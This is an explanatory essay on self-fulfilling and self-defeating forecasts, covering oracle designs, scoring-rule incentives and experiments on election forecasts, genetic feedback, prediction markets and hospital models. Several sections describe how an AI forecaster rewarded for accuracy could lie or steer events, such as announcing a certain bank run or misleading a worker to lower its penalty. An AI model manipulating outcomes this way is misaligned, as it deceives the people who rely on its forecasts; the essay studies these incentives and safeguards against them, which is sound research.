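Heitzig gives a formula for how the founder's chances react to each announcement. If the oracle starts by announcing 40% and then keeps announcing the chance that its last announcement produced, it gets 31%, 23%, 17%, 14% and so on, down towards 10%. Any start below 80% leads to 10%, and any start above 80% leads to 90%. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are called its basin of attraction. The reaction function's slope at 80% is 1.17, and because this is above 1, repeated announcements don't settle at 80% unless they start exactly there.

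The oracle could follow a rule, such as always naming the most hopeful equilibrium, but someone would have to choose the rule. In a post about AI systems used as oracles, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that predicts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction can come true. We would like it to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but we could rely on it to do that only if it shared human values. Part of the appeal of a system that only answers questions was that it wouldn't have to share them.

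### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's remedy is to take away the oracle's choice of answer. The oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set it reports.

Let f(C) be the company's chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. If C is empty, the oracle says nothing and the chance is the baseline 40%. Requiring f(C) to be one of the numbers in C is too weak to settle on one answer. The set containing only 10% passes, and so does the set containing only 90%. These sets have no number in common, so no passing set is contained in all the others. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also always passes, but it gives the founder no information. The requirement also does not account for how people interpret a set. A founder who hears "10% or 90%" may decide the chance is really 90% and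 act on that.

Heitzig therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is a reading of the oracle's answer C, and can be any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set. Whichever reading the founder acts on, the resulting chance must be in C. Every number in C must also result from some reading, so the oracle cannot include numbers that could never come true.

Such a set always exists. Let F(C) be the set of all chances that narrower readings of C would produce. Enlarging C adds narrower readings without removing any, so F(C) can gain members but not lose them. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a smallest set for which F(C) = C, which the oracle reports. If the answer has no effect on the event, this set contains only the ordinary probability.

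The oracle can build the set starting from nothing. Staying silent would give 40%, so 40% must be in the set. Announcing 40% would give 31%, so 31% must be in it too. At the next step, announcing 31% would give 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" would give 27%. The oracle keeps adding numbers like this, along with any limits they approach. The final answer to the founder contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus separate points above that, including 27%, 31% and 40%.

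Unlike the proofs from 1954, this one doesn't need continuity, so it gives an answer even for the worker with the sharp threshold, for whom no single number was correct. His set is "20% or 50%", from which he can still infer that he is Threatened, because a Safe worker would hear "0%".

### What the set costs

The founder's answer is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may only report intervals. The result is then simple under two conditions:

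- The reaction function for single numbers is continuous and never falls.
- Announcing a range never produces a chance outside the range of chances that its individual numbers would produce.

The answer is then the interval from the baseline to the equilibrium that repeated asking would reach from there. The first condition rules out self-defeating forecasts, including most of the worker's. The founder's case fails the second, because Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles her and pulls her chances back towards 40%. Her interval is still 10% to 40%, the same as the rule would have given.

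This answer leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would come true. Heitzig argues that the omission is justified because someone who honestly starts from the baseline would never reach them. He also offers a more even-handed version, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every equilibrium probability. For the founder, this set runs from 10% to 90%. If she hears that range, her chance of success is about 41%, almost the same as if she had never asked.

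The smaller answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the chance without an answer were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%. If it were 81%, the interval would be 81% to 90%. A two-point change in the baseline therefore switches the founder's forecast from gloomy to cheerful, and nobody can check the baseline because the oracle does give an answer. Heitzig had objected to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, but his own answer now depends on a very similar question.

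So the rule stops the oracle from choosing between equilibria, but an oracle with a hidden preference could still bias its estimates of how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem, since only the answer given can be checked against an outcome. People must also choose between his two versions beforehand, which he calls a real modelling decision.

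### Why a forecaster paid for accuracy may lie

An oracle tells the truth by definition, but a real forecaster may need a reason to. For ordinary forecasts, a proper scoring rule provides one. A common example is the Brier penalty, (p − y)², where p is the announced probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a fixed chance q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

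The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which she can't change, so she does best by announcing q.

If her announcement changes the chance to g(p), the expected penalty becomes

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

Now she can also reduce the second term, by making the event easier to predict. At an equilibrium probability p*, the slope of this expression is

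g′(p*)(1 − 2p*)

where g′ is the slope of the reaction function. Unless g is flat at p* or p* is exactly 50%, the slope isn't zero, and she can lower her expected penalty by announcing a slightly different number.

Even when there is an equilibrium at 50%, she may do better by announcing a dishonest forecast. Suppose g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, a strongly self-fulfilling case in which 50% is the only equilibrium and so the only honest forecast. If she announces 50%, her expected penalty is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. If she announces 100%, the true chance becomes 90% and her expected penalty is only 0.10. Announcing 0% makes the true chance 10% and gives the same penalty of 0.10.

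The temptation to lie is usually weaker for self-defeating forecasts. In the Threatened worker case with the gentle reaction, g(p) = 0.5 − 0.6p, the equilibrium probability is 31.25%, but the forecaster does best by announcing about 36%. This frightens the worker into working harder and lowers his risk to 28%. The forecaster gains because 28% is further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The lie also leaves the worker 1.4 units better off on average, though the forecaster's reward doesn't depend on his welfare.

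The size of the lie follows from the same calculation. If her best announcement is not 0% or 100%, it satisfies

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½)

Her error is the slope of the reaction function multiplied by how far her announcement is from 50%. For the worker, that is −0.6 × −0.136, or about 8 percentage points.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier penalty. For each rule, they can construct a reaction function with a single equilibrium where a different announcement earns more than the equilibrium one. If we drew smooth reaction functions at random from a suitably varied family, the best announcement would almost never be an equilibrium, leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1.

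To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecaster's best list of probabilities and the true one, averaged 0.10. Real reactions need not resemble random linear ones, but the simulation shows that the errors are not always negligible.

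When there are several equilibria, rewarding accuracy can also determine which one comes about. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Under the Brier penalty, the system would do best by announcing that a run is certain, which would make a run 94.6% likely. Its expected penalty would be 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best announcement that keeps the bank safe.

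### Changing the scoring rule

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the forecaster arbitrarily close to an honest answer, provided we know the steepest slope of the reaction function. The stakes under these rules rise exponentially with the announced probability, so a small error costs her more than she could gain by influencing the event.

In theory, this works for g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Such a rule can lead the forecaster to announce 55%, which makes the true chance 54%. But a small mistake near 67% would cost her about 600,000 times as much as the same mistake near 50%. Nobody would pay a person on those terms, and an AI system trained on them might learn to predict badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has very uneven stakes. When there are several equilibria, such rules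 also still favour either the highest or the lowest.

For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Some error remains under any rule. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### Paying for advice about a decision

A conditional forecast can ensure that a correct answer exists, but not that a forecaster will give it. Suppose a worker in worse trouble than before has a 90% risk of losing his job if he carries on and a 50% risk if he makes the effort. If losing the job counts as a loss of 100 and the effort as a loss of 16, he should make the effort, because his expected loss is then 66 instead of 90.

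An adviser paid according to the Brier penalty would prefer him to carry on. If she tells the truth, he makes the effort and her expected penalty is 0.25. If she says "90% and 80%", effort no longer looks worthwhile, so he carries on. The 90% is then accurate, and her expected penalty is 0.09. Nobody tests the 80%, and her lie leaves him 24 units worse off.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can reliably prevent it if the client always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, so it rewards accuracy without favouring good outcomes over bad ones.

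In Boeken and colleagues' traffic example, a forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible one there, so that everyone takes Route B, where she can forecast well. They also prove a broader impossibility theorem. If we know nothing about how people choose their actions after hearing the forecast, no ordinary scoring rule applied to the forecast for the action taken can guarantee honesty even about that action. In the worst case, every nearly correct forecast leads people to an action whose result is hard to predict, while a slightly less accurate one leads them to an action whose result is easier to predict. The forecaster then lies about both the action people take and the one they don't.

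Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is to pay the adviser according to how well things turn out for the client, an idea from earlier work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. This aligns her interests with his but doesn't require her forecast to be exact, because any forecast that leads him to the best action earns the same. So they add a small bonus for accuracy, which must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions.

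Suppose the worker's results are scored from 0 (making the effort and losing the job anyway) to 1 (the best possible result). His two actions then differ in value by 24/116, or about 0.21. Suppose also that the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2. If the adviser steered him away from the effort, she would gain 0.03 for accuracy but lose 0.21 because of his worse result, so she tells him the truth about effort.

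This suits a client who can say what each outcome is worth to him. Hudson points out that assigning these values is often difficult, and that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or whether he can report it honestly. Using the scheme with an AI system that advises on many matters at once would require writing down the value of every outcome, which is most of the problem that people hoped to avoid by using an oracle.

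The second repair is to stop charging the forecaster for unpredictability. This requires several similar cases. Suppose n people hear the same forecast p and take the same action, and the event happens to a share s of them. Boeken and colleagues' penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term removes the part of the squared error that comes from chance, so the expected penalty is (p − g(p))², the square of the forecaster's true error. Under the self-fulfilling reaction function 0.1 + 0.8p, the expected penalty is now 0.01 for announcing 100% and zero for announcing the honest 50%.

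This repair works no matter how the forecast affects the event, as long as some correct forecast exists. But it needs at least two people for each action taken, so it can't help a worker whose situation is unique. It also removes the reward for lying about an untaken action without adding a reward for telling the truth. The adviser who says "90% and 80%" and the one who says "90% and 50%" both have an expected penalty of zero. When there are several equilibrium probabilities, each of them also has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster has no financial reason to prefer one and can choose among them for other reasons.

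An older proposal gives the adviser a reason to be honest about every action. The client chooses partly at random, taking each action with some known probability, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action he took. A rarely chosen action then counts as much on average as a common one, and she gains nothing by steering his choice. But a worker using this method would sometimes have to carry on when he knew he shouldn't. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. If the probabilities are tiny, an AI system would also need enormous amounts of training data.

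### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one her score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster gains nothing by making the result easier to predict, because that helps her rivals as much as it helps her. She can only earn a positive payment by being more accurate than they are.

The client also needs a rule for conflicting advice. Under the rule Hudson calls optimistic, he believes the most favourable forecast he hears for each action. Suppose two advisers both tell the worker "90% and 80%". He carries on, and neither adviser earns anything because they are equally accurate. But if one of them switches to the truth, "90% and 50%", he believes the 50% and makes the effort. Her expected penalty is then 0.25 and her rival's is 0.34. She gains 0.09 over her rival by telling the truth, so their shared lie is unstable.

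Hudson proves that whenever no adviser could gain by changing her forecast, the client takes his best action and every adviser is honest about that action. The advisers have no reason to lie about the other actions, though smaller errors in those forecasts may not be penalized. He also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum payment can work, which suggests that AI systems are unlikely to acquire the right incentives by accident.

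The client could instead average the forecasts. This also works with two advisers, under a standard assumption about his preferences. It can fail with three or more, because one honest adviser's forecast may not outweigh the others' pessimism about the best action.

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a serious limitation because in practice one may know more than another. An adviser who knows more than her rival about what happens to workers who carry on would win by more if the worker carried on, so she again has a reason to steer him toward carrying on.

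Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network that could profit from its influence became accurate about the action chosen, but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the simulated client's results stopped improving early. Networks trained to compete became more accurate about all the actions, and the client did better. In one version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of a network so that its two forecasts differed, to roughly imitate forecasters with different information. The forecasts were still honest, but Hudson describes the environment as a toy and calls for tests on real data.

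### A field of machine learning

Machine-learning researchers study the same conflict under the name performative prediction, which Perdomo and three co-authors introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then. Its examples include a bank that charges higher interest to customers it thinks will default, which makes them more likely to do so, and a navigation system that sends drivers to the fastest route, which then fills up. Researchers distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise once people use it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data its own use would produce. With g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and the Brier penalty, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues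 regard optimality as typically more desirable because it gives the lowest loss. That is reasonable if the loss measures something we want to reduce, but an oracle can lower its loss by pushing events towards certainty.

### Oracles that cannot gain from their influence

An AI system could come to influence events even if nobody deliberately rewards it for doing so. Hudson notes that a system might search for the answer with the highest expected score and find a manipulative one. Or developers might keep the versions that scored best in use without knowing why they scored well. Researchers have therefore proposed several oracle designs that remove any incentive to influence events.

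Rubi and Johannes would most like a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores its own influence by treating the rest of the world as fixed when it chooses an answer. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. If such an oracle assumes that people will hear an answer from another system just like itself, it may still end up looking for an equilibrium. To avoid this, it could assume that people hear a fixed stand-in answer. If the stand-in is 50%, the oracle tells the founder 42%, since that is her chance after hearing 50%. But once she hears 42%, her chance is about 33%.

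Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is easier to train. In a small, random fraction of cases, the developers hide its answer until the event is over, and they score the oracle only on those cases. It therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, and gives the founder a forecast of 40%.

This training is slow, because developers who hide one answer in ten need 10,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. People also have to do without the hidden answers, and Rubi and Johannes point out that they may not be willing to. Someone who badly wants an answer will ask again in different words. If people read the oracle's second answer, the hidden one is no longer about a world without the oracle's influence.

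Equilibria can also come back if there are two such oracles. In the same post's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each have one predicting the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but everyone will read the other's. The founder could have the same problem if she used two oracles, because if one tells her 90%, the other can correctly answer 90% too, and they could just as consistently agree on 10%.

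The third design is to train the oracle without giving it credit for its influence. Treutlein and Hudson explain how this works in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Training adjusts a system a little at a time in whatever direction would have improved its score. An announcement affects the score both directly and through its effect on the event. A stop-gradient leaves the second effect out of the adjustment. With the Brier penalty, each adjustment then moves the announcement slightly towards what happened, and the announcement stops moving only at an equilibrium probability.

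For g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the oracle would end up at the honest 50%. For the founder, the result depends on where training starts. An oracle that starts at 70% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 85% rises to 90%, but neither aims for the equilibrium it reaches. Treutlein and Hudson think this is safer than letting the oracle choose an equilibrium to suit a goal, although an equilibrium reached by accident can still be bad.

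Large prediction markets behave similarly. A trader who can barely move the market price earns almost nothing from influencing events, so she concentrates on accuracy. Treutlein and Hudson show that if every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to an equilibrium probability.

The founder's example shows how differently these oracles would answer one question:

| Oracle | Announcement | Resulting chance of success |
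|---|---|---|
| Uses its influence to lower its Brier penalty | 0% or 100% | 5% or 95% |
| Ignores its influence, with 50% as a stand-in | 42% | 33% |
| Learns only from unread answers | 40% | 31% |
| Trained without credit for influence | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% |
| Reports Heitzig's interval | 10% to 40% | 22% |

The oracle in the first row has the same expected penalty, 0.05, whether it announces certain failure or certain success, so even a slight preference between them would decide the company's future. The next two give the founder a single definite answer, but it stops being true when she reads it. She would do best with an announcement of 90% or more, but no design in the table reliably gives her one.

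Developers can also undo the third design without noticing. Some common forms of reinforcement learning try out answers and favour those that earned the most, which again gives the system credit for its influence. Trying many training methods and keeping the one with the best total score has the same effect. An oracle may also learn to give answers that make later questions easier, unless it treats each question separately. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce oracles that treat questions separately by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

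Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracle would predict only things it cannot influence. The worker can stay within that limit by asking whether he is Safe or Threatened. The founder could ask what her investors have already decided, but she would still have to estimate her own chance of success.

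## What happened when people were given forecasts of their own outcomes

The examples so far used invented reaction functions. Real ones are hard to measure because people who hear a bad forecast usually have more reason to expect a bad outcome, just as the workers who put in overtime were more often Threatened. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning forecasts at random.

### Election forecasts and turnout

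Simon's voters switched candidates when they saw a poll. A forecast might also persuade people that voting is pointless. Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump at 70% to 99%. After she lost, she wondered how many people had stayed at home because they thought she had already won.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran two experiments on how people respond to forecasts. In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. Some participants saw the share of the vote that statisticians expected the first candidate to get, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The numbers varied at random, but the vote share and the chance of winning always described the same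 imaginary polls, so that, for example, an expected 55% of the vote went with an 87% chance of winning.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate who is on 52% with a standard error of 2 points. Reporters used to call that a statistical dead heat, but it gives her an 84% chance of getting more than half the vote. The two numbers are consistent, although only the 52% sounds like a close race.

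Participants had trouble translating one kind of number into the other:

| Average answer | After reading "55% of the vote" | After reading "87% chance of winning" |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the vote | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Her chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment had found people underconfident when they saw a probability. Gelman could see no evidence for this in the paper, but the bottom row of the table supports Silver, since people who read "87%" put her chance of winning at only 70%. The same people expected a landslide, as the top row shows, which supports Westwood and colleagues. Many participants seem to have confused her chance of winning with her share of the vote, and 38% gave the same number for both.

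Which row matters depends on how people decide whether to vote. If they ask themselves whether the race will be close, a forecast that makes them expect a landslide could keep them at home even if they don't fully believe the probability. The first experiment couldn't settle this, because about 93% of participants said they would vote, whatever they had read, and they could say so without having to do it.

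In the second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each to play five rounds of a game in two teams. Players gained $2 each time their team won a round and lost $2 each time it lost. In each round they could pay $1 to vote for their team, which supposedly raised its chance of winning. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its probability of winning. The researchers had drawn both figures at random, but the two always favored the same team.

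Players voted less when the forecast was further from 50%. A forecast 20 points away lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9, give or take about 3. The effect was no weaker among players who were good with numbers.

Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of vote share, but they may have missed one because vote shares in their game were always within 10 points of 50%, while probabilities were up to 49 points away. If the two coefficients are in the same units, as they appear to be, the estimated effect per point was nearly as large for vote share (0.13 percentage points, against 0.17 for probability) but much less certain. Forecasts of vote share may discourage voters less than forecasts of probability mainly because vote shares are rarely far from 50%.

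Lower turnout doesn't by itself make a forecast self-defeating. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the favoured team reacted differently from players on the other team, and if both sides lose voters at the same rate, the result doesn't change. Suppose 52% of an electorate supports the favourite, 60% of people on each side would normally vote, and a forecast gives her a 90% chance of winning. If everyone hears the forecast and turnout falls by 6.9 points on both sides, she still gets 52% of the vote, but if only her supporters hear it and their turnout falls by that much, she gets 48.9% and loses.

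The effect of the 2016 forecasts therefore depends on who saw them. Websites that published probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. In the first experiment, seeing a probability made people more certain of the result mainly when their own candidate was ahead. Both findings suggest that the forecasts were self-defeating. But the supporters who follow forecasts most closely may be those who would vote regardless.

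Gelman suggested that forecasts could make a difference if people who followed them were 5% less likely to vote and two-thirds of these followers were Democrats. If these followers made up a third of an evenly divided electorate, this would reduce the Democrat's margin by a little under 0.6 points. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so even the effect Gelman imagined might not have changed who became president.

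An effect on voting would also be hard to detect. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same confusion between chance of winning and vote share. People who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. But Urminsky said they had found no effect on intentions to vote. Gelman objected that the result he had read came from only 198 people, too few to show that the effect was zero. Urminsky answered that the effect was still not significant across four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). He agreed there might be a real effect among millions of voters, but pointed out that neither team's data had established one.

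He also argued that the harm from this bias is partly self-limiting. In a close race, the two kinds of forecast give people similar impressions, so few are misled. In a lopsided race, many are misled, but the winner would change only if a great many of them stayed home.

Data from real elections suggest that people vote less when they think the result is settled. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The gap remained after Westwood and colleagues adjusted for past voting, party and the actual margin. They also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks before, so a forecast would probably lower turnout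 by far less than 12 points.

Experiments in which real voters were told how close a race was have had mixed results. Phone calls about polls that showed a closer race raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards had no effect, perhaps because people didn't read them.

### Genetic results chosen at random

The voters in these studies changed their behavior. A forecast can also affect people directly, as it did the worker who lost sleep after hearing that he was Threatened.

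Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, measured such an effect. They tested people's genes for variants linked to obesity, then told each person, at random, that they had a high-risk or a protective result. In one experiment, 116 people did an exercise test after hearing a result about their exercise capacity. In the other, 107 people ate a meal after hearing a result about how easily they felt full.

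The forecasts were self-fulfilling in both experiments. The results runners were given changed how long they lasted, how hard the exercise felt and how their hearts and lungs responded. In the eating experiment, the results changed how full people felt and their physical signs of fullness. On some measures, the result people were given had a larger effect than the gene they actually had.

The meal experiment is better evidence that a forecast can change an outcome without changing people's choices. A runner who thinks he has bad genes may decide to stop sooner, but nobody decides how their gut will respond to food. Both experiments were short, and the participants had their supposed risk in mind throughout. Turnwald and colleagues suggest that telling people their genetic risk may change the risk itself, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to see who became obese. Common gene variants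 usually have small effects, so it isn't very surprising that a belief sometimes mattered more than a gene.

A more recent experiment, *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. The researchers took cheek swabs from 76 healthy young adults and later gave them invented results. One group was told they had a high genetic risk of being very susceptible to stress. Their written report added that, under stress, people like them released more stress hormones and their heart rates rose more. A second group was told their susceptibility was low. A third was also told their susceptibility to stress was low, but that they had a high risk of type 2 diabetes, which let the researchers check whether any bad news would have the same effect.

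All of them then took a standard laboratory stress test. They gave a speech about why they deserved their favourite job and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, in front of a camera and two unsmiling judges in lab coats.

The ordeal raised everyone's blood pressure, heart rate and level of the stress hormone cortisol. The group given the invented bad stress result did not have a detectably stronger physical reaction than the others, but they were more concerned about their result (2.8 on a five-point scale, against 1.4 and 1.9 in the other groups). They also felt more restless than one of the comparison groups at two points in the afternoon.

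The evidence about restlessness is fairly weak. The group differed from the low-stress group just after hearing the result and from the diabetes group just after the ordeal, but never from both at once. Vogel and colleagues tested three mood scales and found an effect of the results only on this one (p = 0.031). They found no effect on memory or on how much stress people said they had been under in recent months.

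The two teams' findings about the body may not conflict. Vogel and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, because they had about 25 people in each group and lost some cortisol samples to a broken freezer. Most participants believed that the laboratory had analysed their DNA, but those given the bad stress result rated their belief that they were prone to stress at only 3.0 out of 5 on average. They had about 22 years' experience of how they react to stress, so one printout was unlikely to change their minds. People probably know much less about how their genes affect their endurance or appetite. If so, forecasts should have the strongest direct effects when they concern things the listener knows little about.

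Giving people false results isolates the effect of belief, but ethics committees won't let researchers deceive people for months. Vogel and colleagues cite one study that used genuine results over a longer period. Eight months after learning that they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, people did worse on memory tests than carriers who didn't know, so these effects may take time to develop.

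### Prices that everyone can see

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents works as a public forecast of about 60%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such prices can change events by giving people something to coordinate on. For example, many donors may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but each keeps giving because nobody else has stopped. Once a falling price makes the doubts public, each donor can expect the others to stop too. The candidate then runs out of money, and the forecast helps make itself come true. The same price might instead make the forecast wrong by alarming the candidate's supporters or making the other side complacent.

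His main example is Joe Biden's debate in June 2024. On the prediction market Polymarket, the price of a Biden withdrawal reportedly rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day. Biden gave up his campaign for re-election within a month. But donors and party leaders had watched the same debate as the traders, and might have acted the same way without the market.

Nechepurenko admits this problem. Donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and each other as well as to prices, and he says that separating the effect of prices would take natural experiments or statistical methods that researchers don't yet have. He calls the size of the effect an open question but expects most of it to come from donors, journalists and party insiders, since he thinks prices rarely influence ordinary voters directly.

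He proposes an index of which price movements will influence people:

persistence × (1 − two-sidedness) × (1 − concentration)

Persistence is high if a price keeps moving in the same direction after the news. Two-sidedness is high if buyers and sellers trade in similar amounts, which suggests that they disagree about what the news means. Concentration is high if a few large traders hold most of the positions. Nechepurenko applies the index to the price of a Trump victory after three events in 2024:

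| Event | First move | After four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | up 11.1 points | up 2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | up 10.9 points | up 10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | down 3.9 points | down 2.0 points | 0.22 |

On this basis he predicts that only the price change caused by the assassination attempt influenced people much. He doesn't compare these predictions with what donors or journalists did. The scores are also partly guesses, because he had no figures for concentration and judged two-sidedness by eye.

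A deeper problem with the index is that a price will stay up if traders have correctly understood some lasting news, and everyone else will probably react to the same news. So we should expect lasting price changes to come before large changes in behaviour even if nobody outside the market looks at the price. He also confusingly calls the debate a weak signal because the price of a Trump victory soon fell back, but the price that mattered most to people deciding whether to abandon Biden was the price of his withdrawal, and that kept rising.

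Westwood and colleagues describe a forecast that changed for no good reason. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, partial vote counts led FiveThirtyEight's live forecast to jump wrongly, at about 8:15 p.m., to a 60% chance that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives. The price on the PredictIt market then rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The false forecast could hardly have made itself true, since much of the country had finished voting, but it seems to have misled people with money at stake. It may not have been the only cause, because some traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves.

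If prices do influence people, how much a price influences them may have little to do with how accurate it is. Nechepurenko cites Clinton and Huang's comparison of markets on the 2024 elections, in which 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Polymarket was the largest of the three and the most cited. The platforms listed different contracts and had different rules, so the ranking may not reflect how well their traders forecast the same events.

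### When a hospital or school acts on the forecast

People often don't hear the forecasts made about them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up with those patients after discharge, and if this keeps them well, the forecast is self-defeating. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may stop trying to save a patient with a high predicted risk and give only supportive care, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling.

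These examples illustrate a mechanism, and Fybish and Susnjak don't measure how often either happens. The second would be hard to measure. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 90% chance of dying with full treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, and all 100 die. Nobody can tell which ten would have lived with treatment, and from the records the model appears to have slightly underestimated the risk of death. If engineers retrain it on those records, it will give the next 100 such patients a chance of death near 100%, and doctors will have even less reason to treat them.

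Some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so they can give those students extra help. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this as an example of a forecaster who hopes to be wrong. But retraining the model on the results could lead the school to withdraw help that works. Suppose a group of students has a 50% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast is below 60%. The first forecast is 50%, so the school helps and 80% graduate. A model trained on that result forecasts 80% for the next group, so the school gives no help and only 50% graduate. As with the worker described earlier, the sharp threshold means that no single forecast is correct.

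Patients may also change what they tell the forecaster. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate symptoms to qualify for it. The forecast for that patient could then be wrong before anyone acted on it.

### Whether people act on forecasts about their health

Telling people their genetic risk of disease seems a good test of whether forecasts change decisions, since people can often lower the risk by changing how they live. A systematic review, *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined six studies of physical activity with 1,704 participants in total. Some participants learned their genetic risk of conditions such as diabetes, obesity and heart disease, while others got no estimate or one that didn't use their DNA. Learning the genetic risk made almost no difference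 to how active they were. The estimated effect was −0.03 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with effects from −0.14 to 0.07.

All but one of those studies relied on people's own reports of their activity. An English trial, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, measured activity directly. Its 569 middle-aged participants all received standard lifestyle advice. A third also received an estimate of their type 2 diabetes risk based on their genes, and another third received one based on ordinary physical measurements. After eight weeks, the people who knew their genetic risk were not significantly more active than those who had received only the advice. The difference was 0.85 kilojoules per kilogram of body weight per day (confidence interval −2.07 to 3.77). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4.1, which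 is above that interval, so they could fairly confidently rule out an effect that large.

On average, such results did little to get people to exercise, but they may still have been useful. A forecast is useful because people respond differently to different answers, and those responses can cancel out in an average.

Suppose 1,000 workers don't know whether they are Safe or Threatened, and half of each group makes the extra effort. Of the 500 Threatened workers, 175 will lose their jobs. Now suppose an oracle tells every worker their group, and then all the Threatened workers make the effort and none of the Safe ones do. The number of people making the effort is still 500, but only 100 lose their jobs. A study of average effort would find that the oracle had no effect, even though she had saved 75 jobs.

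To test whether people use a genetic result in this way, researchers have to look separately at those who get bad news. The systematic review found only two studies that allowed this for physical activity. The odds of being active were 1.23 times as high among people who learned they had a high-risk gene, but the confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 3.11, so bad news could have halved the odds or tripled them.

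Even if a genetic result doesn't lead anyone to exercise more, it might help with another decision, such as whether to have more frequent check-ups. If it changes no decision, whether the person is better or worse off for knowing depends on any direct effects, like those Turnwald and colleagues found.

### How much people want to know

People seek out some forecasts that they can hardly use. A single voter can do almost nothing about the result of an election, but election forecasts were extremely popular in 2016. On the day before the election, forecasting sites had about half as much traffic as the *New York Times* website. Between August and the election, people posted 281,661 links to the main forecasts on Twitter, and only 28,416 to the main collections of polls on which such forecasts rely.

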